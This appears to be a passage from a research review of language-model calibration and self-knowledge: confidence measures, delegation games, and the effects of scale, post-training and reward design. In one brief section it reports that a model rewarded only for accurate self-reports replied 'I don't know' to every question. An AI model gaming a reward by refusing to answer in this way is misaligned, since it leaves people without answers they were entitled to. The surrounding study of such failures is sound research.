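Overall AUROC can be high even when a model's confidence doesn't follow its new knowledge, because two versions of a model get mostly the same questions right. In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) therefore looked at questions that one version of a model got right and another got wrong. They used checkpoints saved during the original training of three open models. When they applied confidence scores from an early checkpoint to later ones, the overall AUROC was still 0.83 to 0.85, but it was exactly 0.5 on the questions whose results differed.

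They then fine-tuned early checkpoints to state their confidence in an answer and applied the same adjustment to later ones. For each question whose result changed, they checked whether confidence was higher in the right answer than in the wrong one. The score below is the share of questions where confidence was higher in the right answer, minus the share where it was lower, with gains and losses of knowledge weighted equally. A score of 0 is chance, and 0.333 means choosing correctly about two times in three.

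| Confidence judgement | Olmo 3 7B | Marin 8B | Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on early checkpoints, used on later ones | 0.333 | 0.227 | 0.285 |
| Early checkpoint judges the later ones' answers | 0.318 | 0.318 | 0.290 |
| Trained on the later checkpoints | 0.379 | 0.349 | 0.384 |

The early checkpoint judged the later checkpoints' answers about as well as they did, although it didn't have the knowledge they had gained since. It could often recognise the better answer from what it already knew, so most of the apparent success at following new knowledge may be ordinary fact-checking. These scores depend on the answer as well as the question, unlike a yes/no judgement made before answering.

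Wang and colleagues also found that training on several checkpoints sometimes helps. It raised AUROC on the changed questions from 0.642 to 0.806 for Marin, but made almost no difference for the Olmo models. In another experiment, they trained one adjustment to predict correctness at one checkpoint and random labels at the next. It performed no worse at the first checkpoint, but generally failed at the second. Many different rules can fit a single version of a model, so success on that version doesn't show which rule the adjustment has learned.

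When training replaces a fact, a model can also start giving the new answer while still judging the old one correct. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught models invented facts, such as the cure for a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and then retrained them on sentences with a different answer. The models gave the new answer when asked for the cure, but when asked to check a proposed answer, they often accepted both the old one and the new one. The retraining data included no statement that the old answer was wrong.

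### Rewarding accurate self-reports

Park and colleagues tried to improve the judgement itself. As in their test of frontier models, they asked for the answer and the self-report in separate conversations, so the model couldn't base its self-report on an answer it had just written. The reward depends on both replies:

| Answer | Claims to know | Claims not to know |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | 1 |
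| Wrong | 0 | 1 |

If the model has a chance p of answering correctly, replying Yes gives an average reward of 2p and replying No gives 1, so Yes is the better reply when p is above one half. If the reward depended only on accurate self-reports, the model could score well by answering every question badly and always claiming ignorance. When the researchers tried such a reward, the model replied "I don't know" to every question.

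Ordinary training computes how a small change to each parameter would affect the loss on a given text (the gradient). Park and colleagues argue that this suits their task poorly, because the reward depends on two separate conversations. They used an evolution strategy instead:

1. Make 32 copies of the model and add small random changes to all the parameters of each copy.
2. Give each copy 256 trivia questions in both forms and calculate its average reward.
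3. Move the original model's parameters toward the changes in the better copies and away from those in the worse ones.
4. Repeat this 750 times.

If θ is the list of parameters, εᵢ the random changes in copy i, and Fᵢ its reward after rescaling to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then

θ_new = θ + α (1/N) Σᵢ Fᵢ εᵢ

where N is the number of copies and α sets the size of the step.

| Model | d′ before | d′ after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
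|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.20 | 0.93 | 42.9% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.29 | 1.02 | 35.7% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.64 | 0.94 | 50.4% | 60.7% |
| Gemma3 4B | 0.04 | 0.92 | 46.5% | 55.6% |
| Llama3.2 3B | 0.20 | 0.89 | 53.7% | 55.6% |

These small models reached about the same d′ as the best frontier models the researchers tested. The evolution strategy was not essential, since GRPO, a gradient-based reinforcement learning method, also raised d′, to 0.70 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.87 in the 3-billion-parameter one. On the smaller model, however, GRPO took about four times as much computing as the evolution strategy.

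### Invented facts and other languages

To rule out familiarity from the original training, Park and colleagues used FictionalQA, a set of questions about invented events. They taught the 1.5-billion-parameter model the answers to half of the questions, which raised its accuracy to 51.64% but left d′ at about 0.2. They then applied the evolution strategy using only ordinary trivia. This raised d′ on the invented facts to 0.65, although the model had not been trained to judge whether it knew them. They conclude that its judgements drew on its internal state.

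The result doesn't fully support this conclusion. The model had been given half of the questions with their answers, so it could have just recognised the wording of those questions. A better control would also give it the other half without answers, so that both halves were equally familiar.

The d′ of 0.65 is also fragile. After the training, the model's self-reports matched its results on 48.97% of the questions, and always replying No would have matched on 48.91%. These percentages and the d′ together imply that the model replied Yes to roughly one question in a thousand. The 0.65 would then depend on very few Yes replies, and an AUROC would be much more informative.

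The tests in other languages used translated questions and no further training. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, d′ rose from 0.08 to 0.29 in Chinese, from 0.27 to 0.42 in Korean, and from 0.49 to 0.63 in Spanish. The improvement is much smaller than in English, but it therefore can't be only a response to English wording. A heuristic could also carry over, because a translated question keeps its subject and much of its difficulty. In Chinese, the published figures imply that the trained model answered Yes, it knew the answer, to about 97% of the questions, but got only 6% right. As with the learned predictors, some ability to rank questions carried over to new material, but the cut-off between Yes and No did not.

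### New self-knowledge or a better heuristic

Training might create self-knowledge, uncover what was already there, or teach the model a better rule for guessing which questions it can answer. Results from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model give some support to the second possibility. Before training, the probabilities behind its Yes and No replies had an AUROC of 0.67. If confidence follows the normal curves that d′ assumes, this corresponds to a d′ of about 0.63, three times the d′ of its actual replies. More than half of the later gain could therefore have come from a better cut-off between Yes and No. But in the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models, the replies already made nearly full use of the probabilities, so training must have improved how well the probabilities ranked questions the model could answer above those it couldn't.

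Park and colleagues also found that, in the smallest model, the largest tenth of the parameter changes produced about three-quarters of the gain. They suggest that a specialised part of the network may be responsible. However, these parameters were spread fairly evenly through the model, and a new heuristic could equally depend on a few large changes.

A better heuristic is still a serious possible explanation, because the trained Qwen models reached an AUROC of only about 0.75 on trivia. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' text classifier averaged 0.81 on the same dataset without access to the models it was predicting, though those were different models. Neither Fu and colleagues nor Park and colleagues trained an outside model on the same record of right and wrong answers.

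In one of Blandfort and Pawar's tests, models predicted their own behaviour better after fine-tuning. But the average behaviour of other models also became a better predictor of it, because fine-tuning had made the models more typical. Only improvement beyond this gain could reflect self-knowledge. The evolution strategy could also have made models more typical, since it changed their answers as well as their self-reports.

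A stronger experiment would teach a model some invented facts and show it questions about other invented facts equally often, but without the answers. It would then make the model forget some of what it had learned, and compare its judgements with those of an outside model that had seen the same questions and the same earlier results. For the forgotten facts, a judgement based on familiarity would still be Yes, while one based on what the model currently remembers should change to No without retraining.

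## How much depends on how the model is asked?

Before Park and colleagues trained their smallest model, the probabilities behind its Yes and No replies were a better guide to which questions it could answer than the replies themselves. So the same model can look more or less self-aware depending on which output a researcher uses. The wording of the request and the format of the answer also matter, sometimes for reasons that have little to do with what the model knows.

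### Letters, wordings and "none of the above"

Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration on multiple-choice questions, but this depended on having the model reply with a letter. If a model has to write the answer out, it can divide its probability among several wordings, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". A model that was certain of the answer might give 50% to the first wording, 30% to the second and the rest to others, so estimating its confidence from the most likely wording would give only 50%. When it replies with a letter, all of that probability goes to one token.

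"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" also reports a test that replaced the last option of each MMLU exam question with "none of the above". Accuracy fell sharply, and so did calibration on that option. Even the largest model chose it too rarely, and twenty worked examples didn't help. Choosing "none of the above" correctly is closer to knowing whether one knows, because the model has to reject every other option instead of just finding the best one. But the change also made some questions ambiguous, and the model may have learned from real exams that this option is seldom right.

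Results from a third format suggest that the model could in fact judge single answers. Each question appeared once with the right answer and once with a random wrong option, and the model had to label the answer true or false. The largest model was well calibrated, except that it was overconfident when its probabilities were close to 0 or 1.

When the model judged its own answers without worked examples, the probability it assigned to "True" usually stayed near 50%. Adding examples improved calibration more than the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, as we would expect if the examples mainly show the model how to use the scale.

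### Five ways to measure confidence

| Method | What the researcher uses | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | The probability of the answer's own words | Several wordings or right answers share the probability |
| Yes/no probability | The probability of "Yes" or "True" in reply to a question about the answer | The model may tend to agree |
| Stated percentage | A number that the model writes | The model may write the same few numbers every time |
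| Agreement | The share of sampled answers that match | The model may repeat a mistake |
| Probe | A classifier trained on hidden states | It may have learned which questions are hard |

*Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) includes a test question that shows how far these methods can differ. It asks for any prime number below 208, and there are 46 of them. Suppose a model always names one of these primes, each with equal probability. Any answer it gives, such as 101, then has a token probability of 1/46, or about 2%, and two sampled answers will match only about 2% of the time. These two methods would suggest that the model doesn't know an answer, even though it is always right. But if the model is asked whether 101 is a correct answer, it could reply "True" with a probability near 100%, and it could also state a confidence near 100%.

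Lin and colleagues compared three of the methods on GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model. They trained it on addition and subtraction problems, once to state its confidence and separately to give a true/false probability. The third method used the model's token probabilities without any training. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between confidence and accuracy on new kinds of problem.

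| Method | Several right answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 16.4 | 19.0 |
| Token probability | 33.7 | 9.4 |
| True/false probability | 38.4 | 7.1 |
| The same number every time | 31.1 | 8.5 |

The stated percentage was the best method on one set and the worst on the other. When a question has several right answers, the model's probability is divided among them, which can explain why token probability did badly on those questions. It doesn't explain why the true/false probability did even worse. The true/false method was trained on sums that GPT-3 mostly got wrong, and it was underconfident on these easier questions.

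The stated percentages are also weak evidence that GPT-3 could assess individual answers, because the training rewarded it for recognising which types of problem it was bad at. The training label for each answer was GPT-3's accuracy on that type of problem, so "10 × 10 = 100" could get a low label because GPT-3 was bad at most two-digit multiplication.

### Stated percentages and repeated answers

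Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that the confidence commercial chatbots stated was often better calibrated than the confidence implied by their sampled answers. To measure implied confidence, the researchers sampled ten answers to each question and took the share that matched the most common one. Separately, they asked the chatbot for an answer and the probability that it was right. The table gives the results on trivia. The ranking score is the average accuracy as answers are added from most to least confident, so higher is better.

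| Model | Calibration error, agreement | Calibration error, stated | Ranking, agreement | Ranking, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.869 | 0.879 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.950 | 0.937 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.915 | 0.839 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.882 | 0.903 |

Stating a probability improved calibration in all four models, but improved ranking in only two and clearly worsened it in Claude 1. Asking for two guesses, each with its own probability, reduced ChatGPT's calibration error further, to 0.050. Tian and colleagues compare this with the finding that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives.

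Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, were less favourable about stated confidence. The models mostly gave multiples of five between 80% and 100%, much as people do, and even GPT-4's stated confidence had an average AUROC of only 0.627 across eight datasets. When GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning on the GSM8K maths problems, it stated 100% confidence every time. Its calibration error was only 0.064 because it got 93.6% of them right, but its confidence could not be used to tell which answers were wrong.

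Agreement among samples worked much better than stated confidence on these problems. For GPT-3.5, using agreement among five answers raised the AUROC from 0.548 to 0.927. Agreement helps here because right solutions end in the same number and wrong ones usually don't. The average gain over five datasets was smaller, from 0.564 to 0.730.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the first mainly found better calibration on factual questions, while the second found its largest gain in discrimination on maths. Also, asking for confidence can change the answer itself, so Tian and colleagues were sometimes comparing confidence in two different answers.

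### One answer in two prompts

To avoid that problem, Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each answer, its stated confidence and its mark fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when measuring its token probability. They did this for five open chat models on four sets of questions, giving 20 combinations.

One prompt contained only the question. The other was the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a short guess and the probability that it was right. The average token probability was 0.149 with the first prompt and 0.732 with the second. AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757, so the second prompt changed the ranking of the answers as well as their scores.

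The AUROC of the stated confidence was 0.702 throughout. A researcher would conclude from the first prompt that stated confidence is better at finding mistakes, and from the second that it is worse. The better method changed in 8 of the 20 combinations, counting only differences clear enough not to be noise.

Most of the change in AUROC came from telling the model to give only a short guess, rather than from asking for its confidence. A chat model given only a question probably tends to answer in a full sentence, so "Canberra" on its own would have a low probability even if the model was about to name that city. When the models chose between lettered options, AUROC changed by only 0.043 on average and the better method never changed. This supports Kadavath and colleagues' explanation of why letters help.

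Stated confidence was also sensitive to wording. When Kim and Kang supplied correct answers to trivia questions, models were on average 0.114 more confident in the dataset's standard form of an answer than in another accepted form of it. They were only 0.056 more confident in a right answer than in a plausible wrong one. These figures come from partly different questions, but they suggest that an answer's form can affect confidence more than whether it is true. The models usually used the standard form themselves, so this may be another effect of familiarity.

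### Stated confidence and the model's probabilities

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) compared stated confidence with token probability in 30 open models on eight multiple-choice or yes/no tasks. The average correlation across individual questions was only 0.135. One reason is that one or both measures often barely varied. Smaller base models mostly stated 8 or 10 out of 10, while larger post-trained models often had token probabilities near 1. Two measures can't correlate much when one is almost constant, even if both depend on the same internal estimate. We also can't tell from a low correlation which measure better predicts whether an answer is right.

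Zhang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a "lossy channel", in which many different internal states lead to the same number. That explains why the numbers cluster, but text placed before the question can also add error. When the researchers put criticism, approval or irrelevant text there, stated confidence rose and its correlation with token probability fell. Telling the models to base the number on their own output probabilities made no significant difference.

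Even so, the stated numbers can contain useful information. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 nano answer each question 16 times and chose the final answer by vote. Accuracy was 73.1% with equal votes and 78.3% when each vote counted in proportion to the model's stated confidence. The two conditions used different prompts, though, so asking for confidence may have improved some of the answers.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites evidence that post-trained models of 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time. Its explanation is that these models have an internal signal of confidence but fail to express it. Kumaran and colleagues showed that such a signal can affect the stated confidence of a larger model, Gemma 3 27B. When they replaced the representation of a confident answer with an average, the stated confidence fell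 to the lowest category. Restoring the original hidden state at the line break after the answer brought some of the confidence back, while restoring it at the next position had almost no effect.

Asking a model to report its state might also change that state. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, found signs of this for emotional states such as wellbeing and interest. They trained probes for these states in eight models and asked the models to rate themselves from 0 to 9. Even where the ratings clearly correlated with the probe scores, scores taken before the question explained only 2.0% of the variation in ratings, compared with 13.6% for scores taken after it. Asking about the length of the last reply changed the probe scores just as much, so the effect doesn't depend on asking about feelings.

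Confidence in an answer may depend less on how the model is asked. Zhang and colleagues found that removing the request for confidence left accuracy unchanged and had little effect on token probabilities. In Kumaran and colleagues' study, the model also computed its confidence estimate before it reached the request.

### Having the model act on its confidence

Another approach is to ask for no report at all. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapted experiments in which animals can skip a trial when they are unsure. His "Delegate Game" works as follows:

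1. The model answers every question in an ordinary test, which shows what it gets right.
2. It then sees a record of an earlier round, including how often a fictional teammate was right.
3. For each new question, it either answers or passes the question to the teammate. The goal is to get as many right answers as possible between them.

A model that can tell what it knows should keep the questions it got right in the first test and delegate the others. Ackerman measured the correlation between getting a question right and keeping it, controlling for clues such as the question's subject, length and difficulty for people.

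Many of the 17 models, released between early 2024 and August 2025, showed a statistically significant effect, and newer models tended to do better. But the highest correlation was 0.3, and few models showed an effect on every set of questions. If a model got half the questions right and delegated half, a simple correlation of 0.3 would mean it chose correctly whether to delegate 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

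This measure probably understates what the models could detect, because a model can be unsure and still guess correctly. Where possible, Ackerman also measured the model's uncertainty in the first test by how widely it spread its probability over the options. The correlation between this uncertainty and delegation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model.

A model might delegate a question without judging its own confidence. If no answer has a high probability, the symbol for "delegate" could be the most probable output for that reason alone. Ackerman therefore ran a version in which the model replied only "answer" or "delegate", and models could still succeed.

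### Facts, reasoning and answer formats

An earlier report on the game, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, seemed to show a large difference between reasoning and factual recall. Eight of 11 models improved their accuracy by delegating on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, but only two did so on SimpleQA, which asks for short factual answers. Ackerman had expected the opposite, since people seem to find it easier to tell quickly whether they know a fact.

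The two sets differ in format as well as in the kind of knowledge they test, so the researchers made a short-answer version of GPQA and a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA. Several models that had failed on the factual questions succeeded when given answer options, and most did worse on the science questions without them. The difference in results therefore seemed to come mainly from the format.

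Accuracy gains also depend on how readily a model delegates and on whether it changes its answers between the test and the game. Both factors affect the correlation less. In the larger study, the correlation did not differ significantly between factual and reasoning questions (P = 0.32) or between multiple choice and short answers (P = 0.08), though the second result does not rule out a modest effect of format.

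Ackerman's result is compatible with Ashuach and colleagues' finding that models have privileged knowledge for facts but not for maths. Ashuach and colleagues compared each model with an outside model, which Ackerman did not do. His models could have chosen well by using general knowledge about which questions are hard for any model.

### Why the models did not do better

OpenAI's models were significantly biased toward answering in 15 of 16 tests, and GPT-5 had the strongest bias. Some models rarely delegated even to a teammate with a perfect record. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's accuracy above what either member would have achieved alone, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA.

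The models also relied on misleading clues, which made up nearly 30% of the question features that significantly predicted delegation. For example, several models tended to delegate factual questions with numerical answers, although they had done better than average on those.

In a second game, the model was told that its earlier answer was wrong, without seeing that answer, and had to give a different one. To succeed, it would need to predict what it had said before. After allowing for changes that also occurred with a neutral prompt, models changed their answers at most half as often as they should have. Only GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 showed, on both sets of questions, an effect that Ackerman could not explain by simpler strategies. Most of the models that had done well at delegating did not, so judging whether one knows an answer and predicting what one would answer may be separate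 abilities.

### Self-report or self-knowledge

When a model's stated confidence in an answer disagrees with the token probability, the first thing to doubt is the stated confidence. A model whose stated confidence is always 100% may still contain information about which answers are likely to be wrong, and other methods often find some. Similarly, if the tone or wording of the prompt changes the stated confidence but not the other measures, this is mainly evidence that the stated confidence is unreliable.

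But this defence doesn't establish self-knowledge. When agreement among samples is the measure, the researcher compares the answers, and the model never processes them together. Token probability shows that a model is uncertain but doesn't show that it can recognise its uncertainty. A defender of self-knowledge also can't just choose whichever method works best on each task.

Delegation is a better test because the model has to use the information, and a habit of writing round numbers can't cause poor performance. A reluctance to delegate still can, but that would be a failure of control, not monitoring. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) also found that control and monitoring don't always go together. Across 14 models, those that more often declined or hedged on questions beyond their knowledge were not reliably better calibrated when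 they did answer, though with so few models the study could easily have missed a moderate link.

But reluctance doesn't explain why models delegated the wrong questions. The small correlations and the misleading clues suggest that models make only limited use of what they know about themselves, even when they don't have to state it.

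## What scale and post-training change

Many of the models in these experiments were small or had no post-training, so the results may not apply to the assistants most people use. A larger model might judge its own knowledge better, and tuning it into an assistant might make that judgement less accurate.

### Trends with size

Kadavath and colleagues found that most measures improved as their models grew from 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. Calibration error on multiple-choice questions fell, and P(IK) predictors trained only on trivia got better at ranking questions from other tasks. Keeping only the answers with a P(True) above 0.5 raised accuracy more in the larger models. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that, as models grow, they improve faster at checking answers than at producing them.

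In a newer series of tests, Fu and colleagues asked seven models whether they could answer factual questions, first without special training and then after teaching them new facts and training them to judge whether they could answer. The accuracy figures are from before this training.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, untrained | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20% | 0.519 | 0.730 |
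| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | 0.529 | 0.777 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39% | 0.739 | 0.790 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% | 0.724 | 0.824 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66% | 0.762 | 0.830 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 0.819 | 0.839 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 74% | 0.672 | 0.735 |

Most of the rise in AUROC among the untrained Qwen models came between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, where accuracy grew by only 4 points. Between the two smallest models, accuracy grew by 15 points but AUROC hardly changed. The models' judgement of whether they knew an answer therefore didn't improve simply because they knew more facts. The Llama model had the highest accuracy but a lower AUROC than a Qwen model less than half its size.

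Training narrowed the gap between the smallest and largest Qwen models from 0.30 to 0.11. If the training uncovered information the small models already held, rather than only teaching them which questions are hard, then much of the trend with size reflects how well a model handles this kind of request.

### How accuracy affects the measures

Larger models get more questions right, and this alone can make their self-assessment look better. For example, GPT-4 had a low calibration error on GSM8K, even though it always stated 100% confidence, because it answered most of the questions correctly.

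The benefit of keeping only the answers that a model accepts also depends on accuracy. Suppose models of every size accept 80% of their right answers and 30% of their wrong ones. If a model's overall accuracy is *a*, its accuracy on the answers it accepts is

0.8a / (0.8a + 0.3(1 − a))

Models that are equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones can gain different amounts of accuracy, depending on how accurate they were to begin with. Accuracy could rise from 5% to 12%, from 30% to 53%, or from 80% to 91%, and the second gain is more than three times the first. Some of the larger gains that Kadavath and colleagues found could have arisen this way, because their small models failed almost every problem on the harder tasks.

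Those failures also distorted the Brier score. On programming problems, a small model could score well just by rejecting everything it wrote, so the score did not improve with size. However, Kadavath and colleagues found no clear relation between accuracy and calibration error across a large collection of multiple-choice tasks. This is some evidence that rising accuracy was not the only reason calibration error fell.

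Very high accuracy can also make a model's confidence hard to evaluate. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), one model answered every question correctly with an average confidence of 0.786. It looks underconfident, and its AUROC can't be calculated because there are no wrong answers to compare with the right ones.

AUROC doesn't depend directly on the share of right answers, but it can still differ between a stronger and a weaker model because they make different mistakes. If the stronger model's errors are mostly common misconceptions, they may be harder to detect than those of a weaker model that is often guessing.

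### Why base models are calibrated

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer a theory of why learning to predict text produces calibrated answers. Model size plays no direct part in the theory. To measure a model's confidence, they sample 50 answers to a question and group them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. The confidence is the share of samples in the largest group.

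Suppose that on questions where the largest group has 70% of the probability, it is right only 60% of the time. The model could then improve its predictions by making every answer *z* in that group slightly less likely:

p_new(z) ∝ p(z) × exp(τ) if z is in the largest group, and p(z) otherwise

where τ is a negative number. Lowering the group's probability to 60% reduces this part of the average loss from −(0.6 log 0.7 + 0.4 log 0.3) = 0.696 to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss. They then assume that training has already made every such improvement that the model could easily learn. They have only partial proofs for this part of the argument.

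The adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can predict, before it starts to write, how likely its answer is to have each meaning. The theory therefore requires a kind of self-knowledge about what the model is going to say, but not knowledge of which answer is correct.

The theory predicts that base models will be calibrated when they answer directly. It also predicts that calibration may fail after training by reward, or when a model reasons in writing and can't foresee its answer. Tests on models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters largely agreed with these predictions. Base models that answered directly were well calibrated at every size, and more accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. When base models reasoned in writing about maths, they were underconfident. Their most common answer was nearly always right, but many of their sampled answers differed from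 it.

This result doesn't contradict the 2022 trend, which concerned probabilities on multiple-choice questions. It also isn't evidence about discrimination, and base models look worse on some other measures. In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) tested 16 pre-trained models on simple facts and found most of them overconfident. The best-calibrated scores took account of how a model's answers changed when the researchers reworded the statement.

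### How rewards sharpen probabilities

Training by reward treats uncertainty differently from learning to predict text. Suppose that for a certain kind of question, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%, and the model can't tell which case it faces. A model that is learning to predict text does best by giving A a probability of 60%. If it instead earns one point for each right answer, giving A with probability p earns on average

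0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p

The expected reward is highest at p = 1, when the model always answers A. The same happens when the reward reflects which answers people prefer. Even if people prefer one answer only slightly on average, the model earns the most reward by giving it every time, and its probabilities then no longer show how uncertain it is.

Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the answers people prefer. The model seemed badly calibrated, but using a temperature of 2.5 to compute its probabilities largely fixed the problem on three sets of questions. For example, if a base model gives two options 70% and 30%, post-training might raise the first to 89% by multiplying the gap between their raw scores by 2.5. A temperature of 2.5 divides the scores by 2.5, which would bring the first option back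 to 70%.

With two options, this kind of sharpening never changes how answers rank by confidence, so a model can lose calibration without losing any discrimination. Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that adjusting the temperature can't fix.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the best-known example of post-training making calibration worse. It charts the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to the lettered options on part of the MMLU exam set. Before post-training, these probabilities closely matched how often the options were right, but afterwards the match was significantly worse. The charts show only calibration, so GPT-4 may still have tended to give right answers higher probabilities than wrong ones.

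The effect of post-training on calibration depends on the method. Nakkiran and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter Mistral base model and a version trained to imitate example answers were both better calibrated than a version with further training by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also reports the worst calibration for DPO among the methods it compares. This fits the theory, because learning from examples, unlike learning from preferences, still rewards accurate probabilities.

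The chat format may add to the problem. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies it.

### Reasoning before stating confidence

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six such models with ordinary assistants built from the same or similar 32-billion-parameter models. Each model answered a question and then chose one of ten levels of confidence, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning models did better in 33 of 36 combinations of model and dataset. The table gives results on TriviaQA for three pairs, with the ordinary model first.

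| Pair | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 and R1-Distill-Qwen | 71.8%, 72.7% | 0.129, 0.042 | 0.769, 0.782 |
| GLM-4 and GLM-Z1 | 81.4%, 82.4% | 0.084, 0.029 | 0.675, 0.777 |
| EXAONE-3.5 and EXAONE-Deep | 71.5%, 68.7% | 0.130, 0.104 | 0.749, 0.763 |

Accuracy hardly changed, so it can't explain the improvement. Calibration improved much more consistently than discrimination, which rose substantially in only one of these pairs. Yoon and colleagues also tested Qwen3 with its reasoning switched on and off, which should be the cleanest comparison. But the published figures for Qwen3 with reasoning are identical on every measure to those of another model, QwQ, so one set is probably a mistake.

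To find out which part of the reasoning helps, the researchers edited R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning and asked for its confidence again. Removing the passage where it assessed its own confidence raised calibration error on trivia only from 0.042 to 0.063. Removing the places where it considered alternatives or changed its mind raised the error to 0.161 and lowered AUROC from 0.782 to 0.734. Removing phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" worsened calibration but raised AUROC to 0.837, because the model then mostly gave one of two confidence levels, which separated right answers from wrong ones well.

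Ordinary models also improved when the prompt included three examples of this kind of reasoning. GLM-4's AUROC on trivia rose from 0.631 to 0.796. Forcing reasoning models to reason for longer did not reliably help.

These results fit the view that a model infers its confidence from cues, such as the rival answers in its reasoning. They aren't evidence of privileged knowledge, because an outsider could read the same reasoning.

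Other results on reasoning models are less favourable. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found better calibration on reasoning tasks but less consistent gains on factual ones, where models that had learned to reason from a small set of examples were often worse calibrated than ordinary assistants. Open reasoning models also said "I don't know" much less often. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) looked at questions that models got wrong however long they reasoned. More reasoning raised the calibration error by 7 percentage points for OpenAI's o3-mini and by 2 for Claude. When every answer is wrong, the calibration error equals the average confidence, so the result shows that reasoning can make a model surer of a mistake, but not that it worsens calibration over all questions.

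### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which gives the model no reason to report doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence *q* along with its answer and added a penalty based on the Brier score:

R = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model can't gain by answering badly and admitting it, as it could with a reward for accurate self-reports alone. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

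p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

This is highest when q = p, where it equals p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right.

Some penalties for poor calibration can reward a model for giving wrong answers. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with an even chance of being right would earn an average of 0.5 for correctness and lose 0.69 to the penalty, for a total of −0.19, even if the model's confidence were perfectly calibrated. An answer sure to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, would score higher, at 0.

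Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that came with eight paragraphs of text, from which they had sometimes removed the relevant ones. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other datasets, including trivia, maths and science.

| Reward | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | AUROC, other datasets | ECE, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
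| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The model trained only on correctness has a calibration error equal to its error rate, which implies that it stated close to 100% confidence every time. Its calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.37 only because it got more answers right. Training made its stated confidence useless for telling right answers from wrong ones but did not remove the information, since the average probability of the words in its answers still separated the two with an AUROC of 0.72.

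The calibration term fixed this with almost no loss of accuracy. On the training task, the model could have done well by noticing that a paragraph was missing, so the other datasets are a better test of whether it can judge its own knowledge. On those, it beat separate classifiers, which had AUROCs of 0.58 and 0.60. The classifiers started from the same base model and learned to judge the answers of the model trained on correctness alone. Because they judged another model's answers and did not write out any reasoning first, the comparison is only weak evidence that a model has an advantage in judging its own answers.

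The method has had less success with agents, which act over many steps. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) added a similar term to the training of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 agent. AUROC rose from 0.697 to 0.729, but the uncertainty interval for the change ran from −0.016 to 0.073, so there may have been no improvement.

### Predicting success before starting a task

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested whether newer and more capable models are better at predicting their own success. It used programming tasks, so the results concern skill more than stored facts. The models came from the Llama, GPT and Claude families, and the most recent were GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

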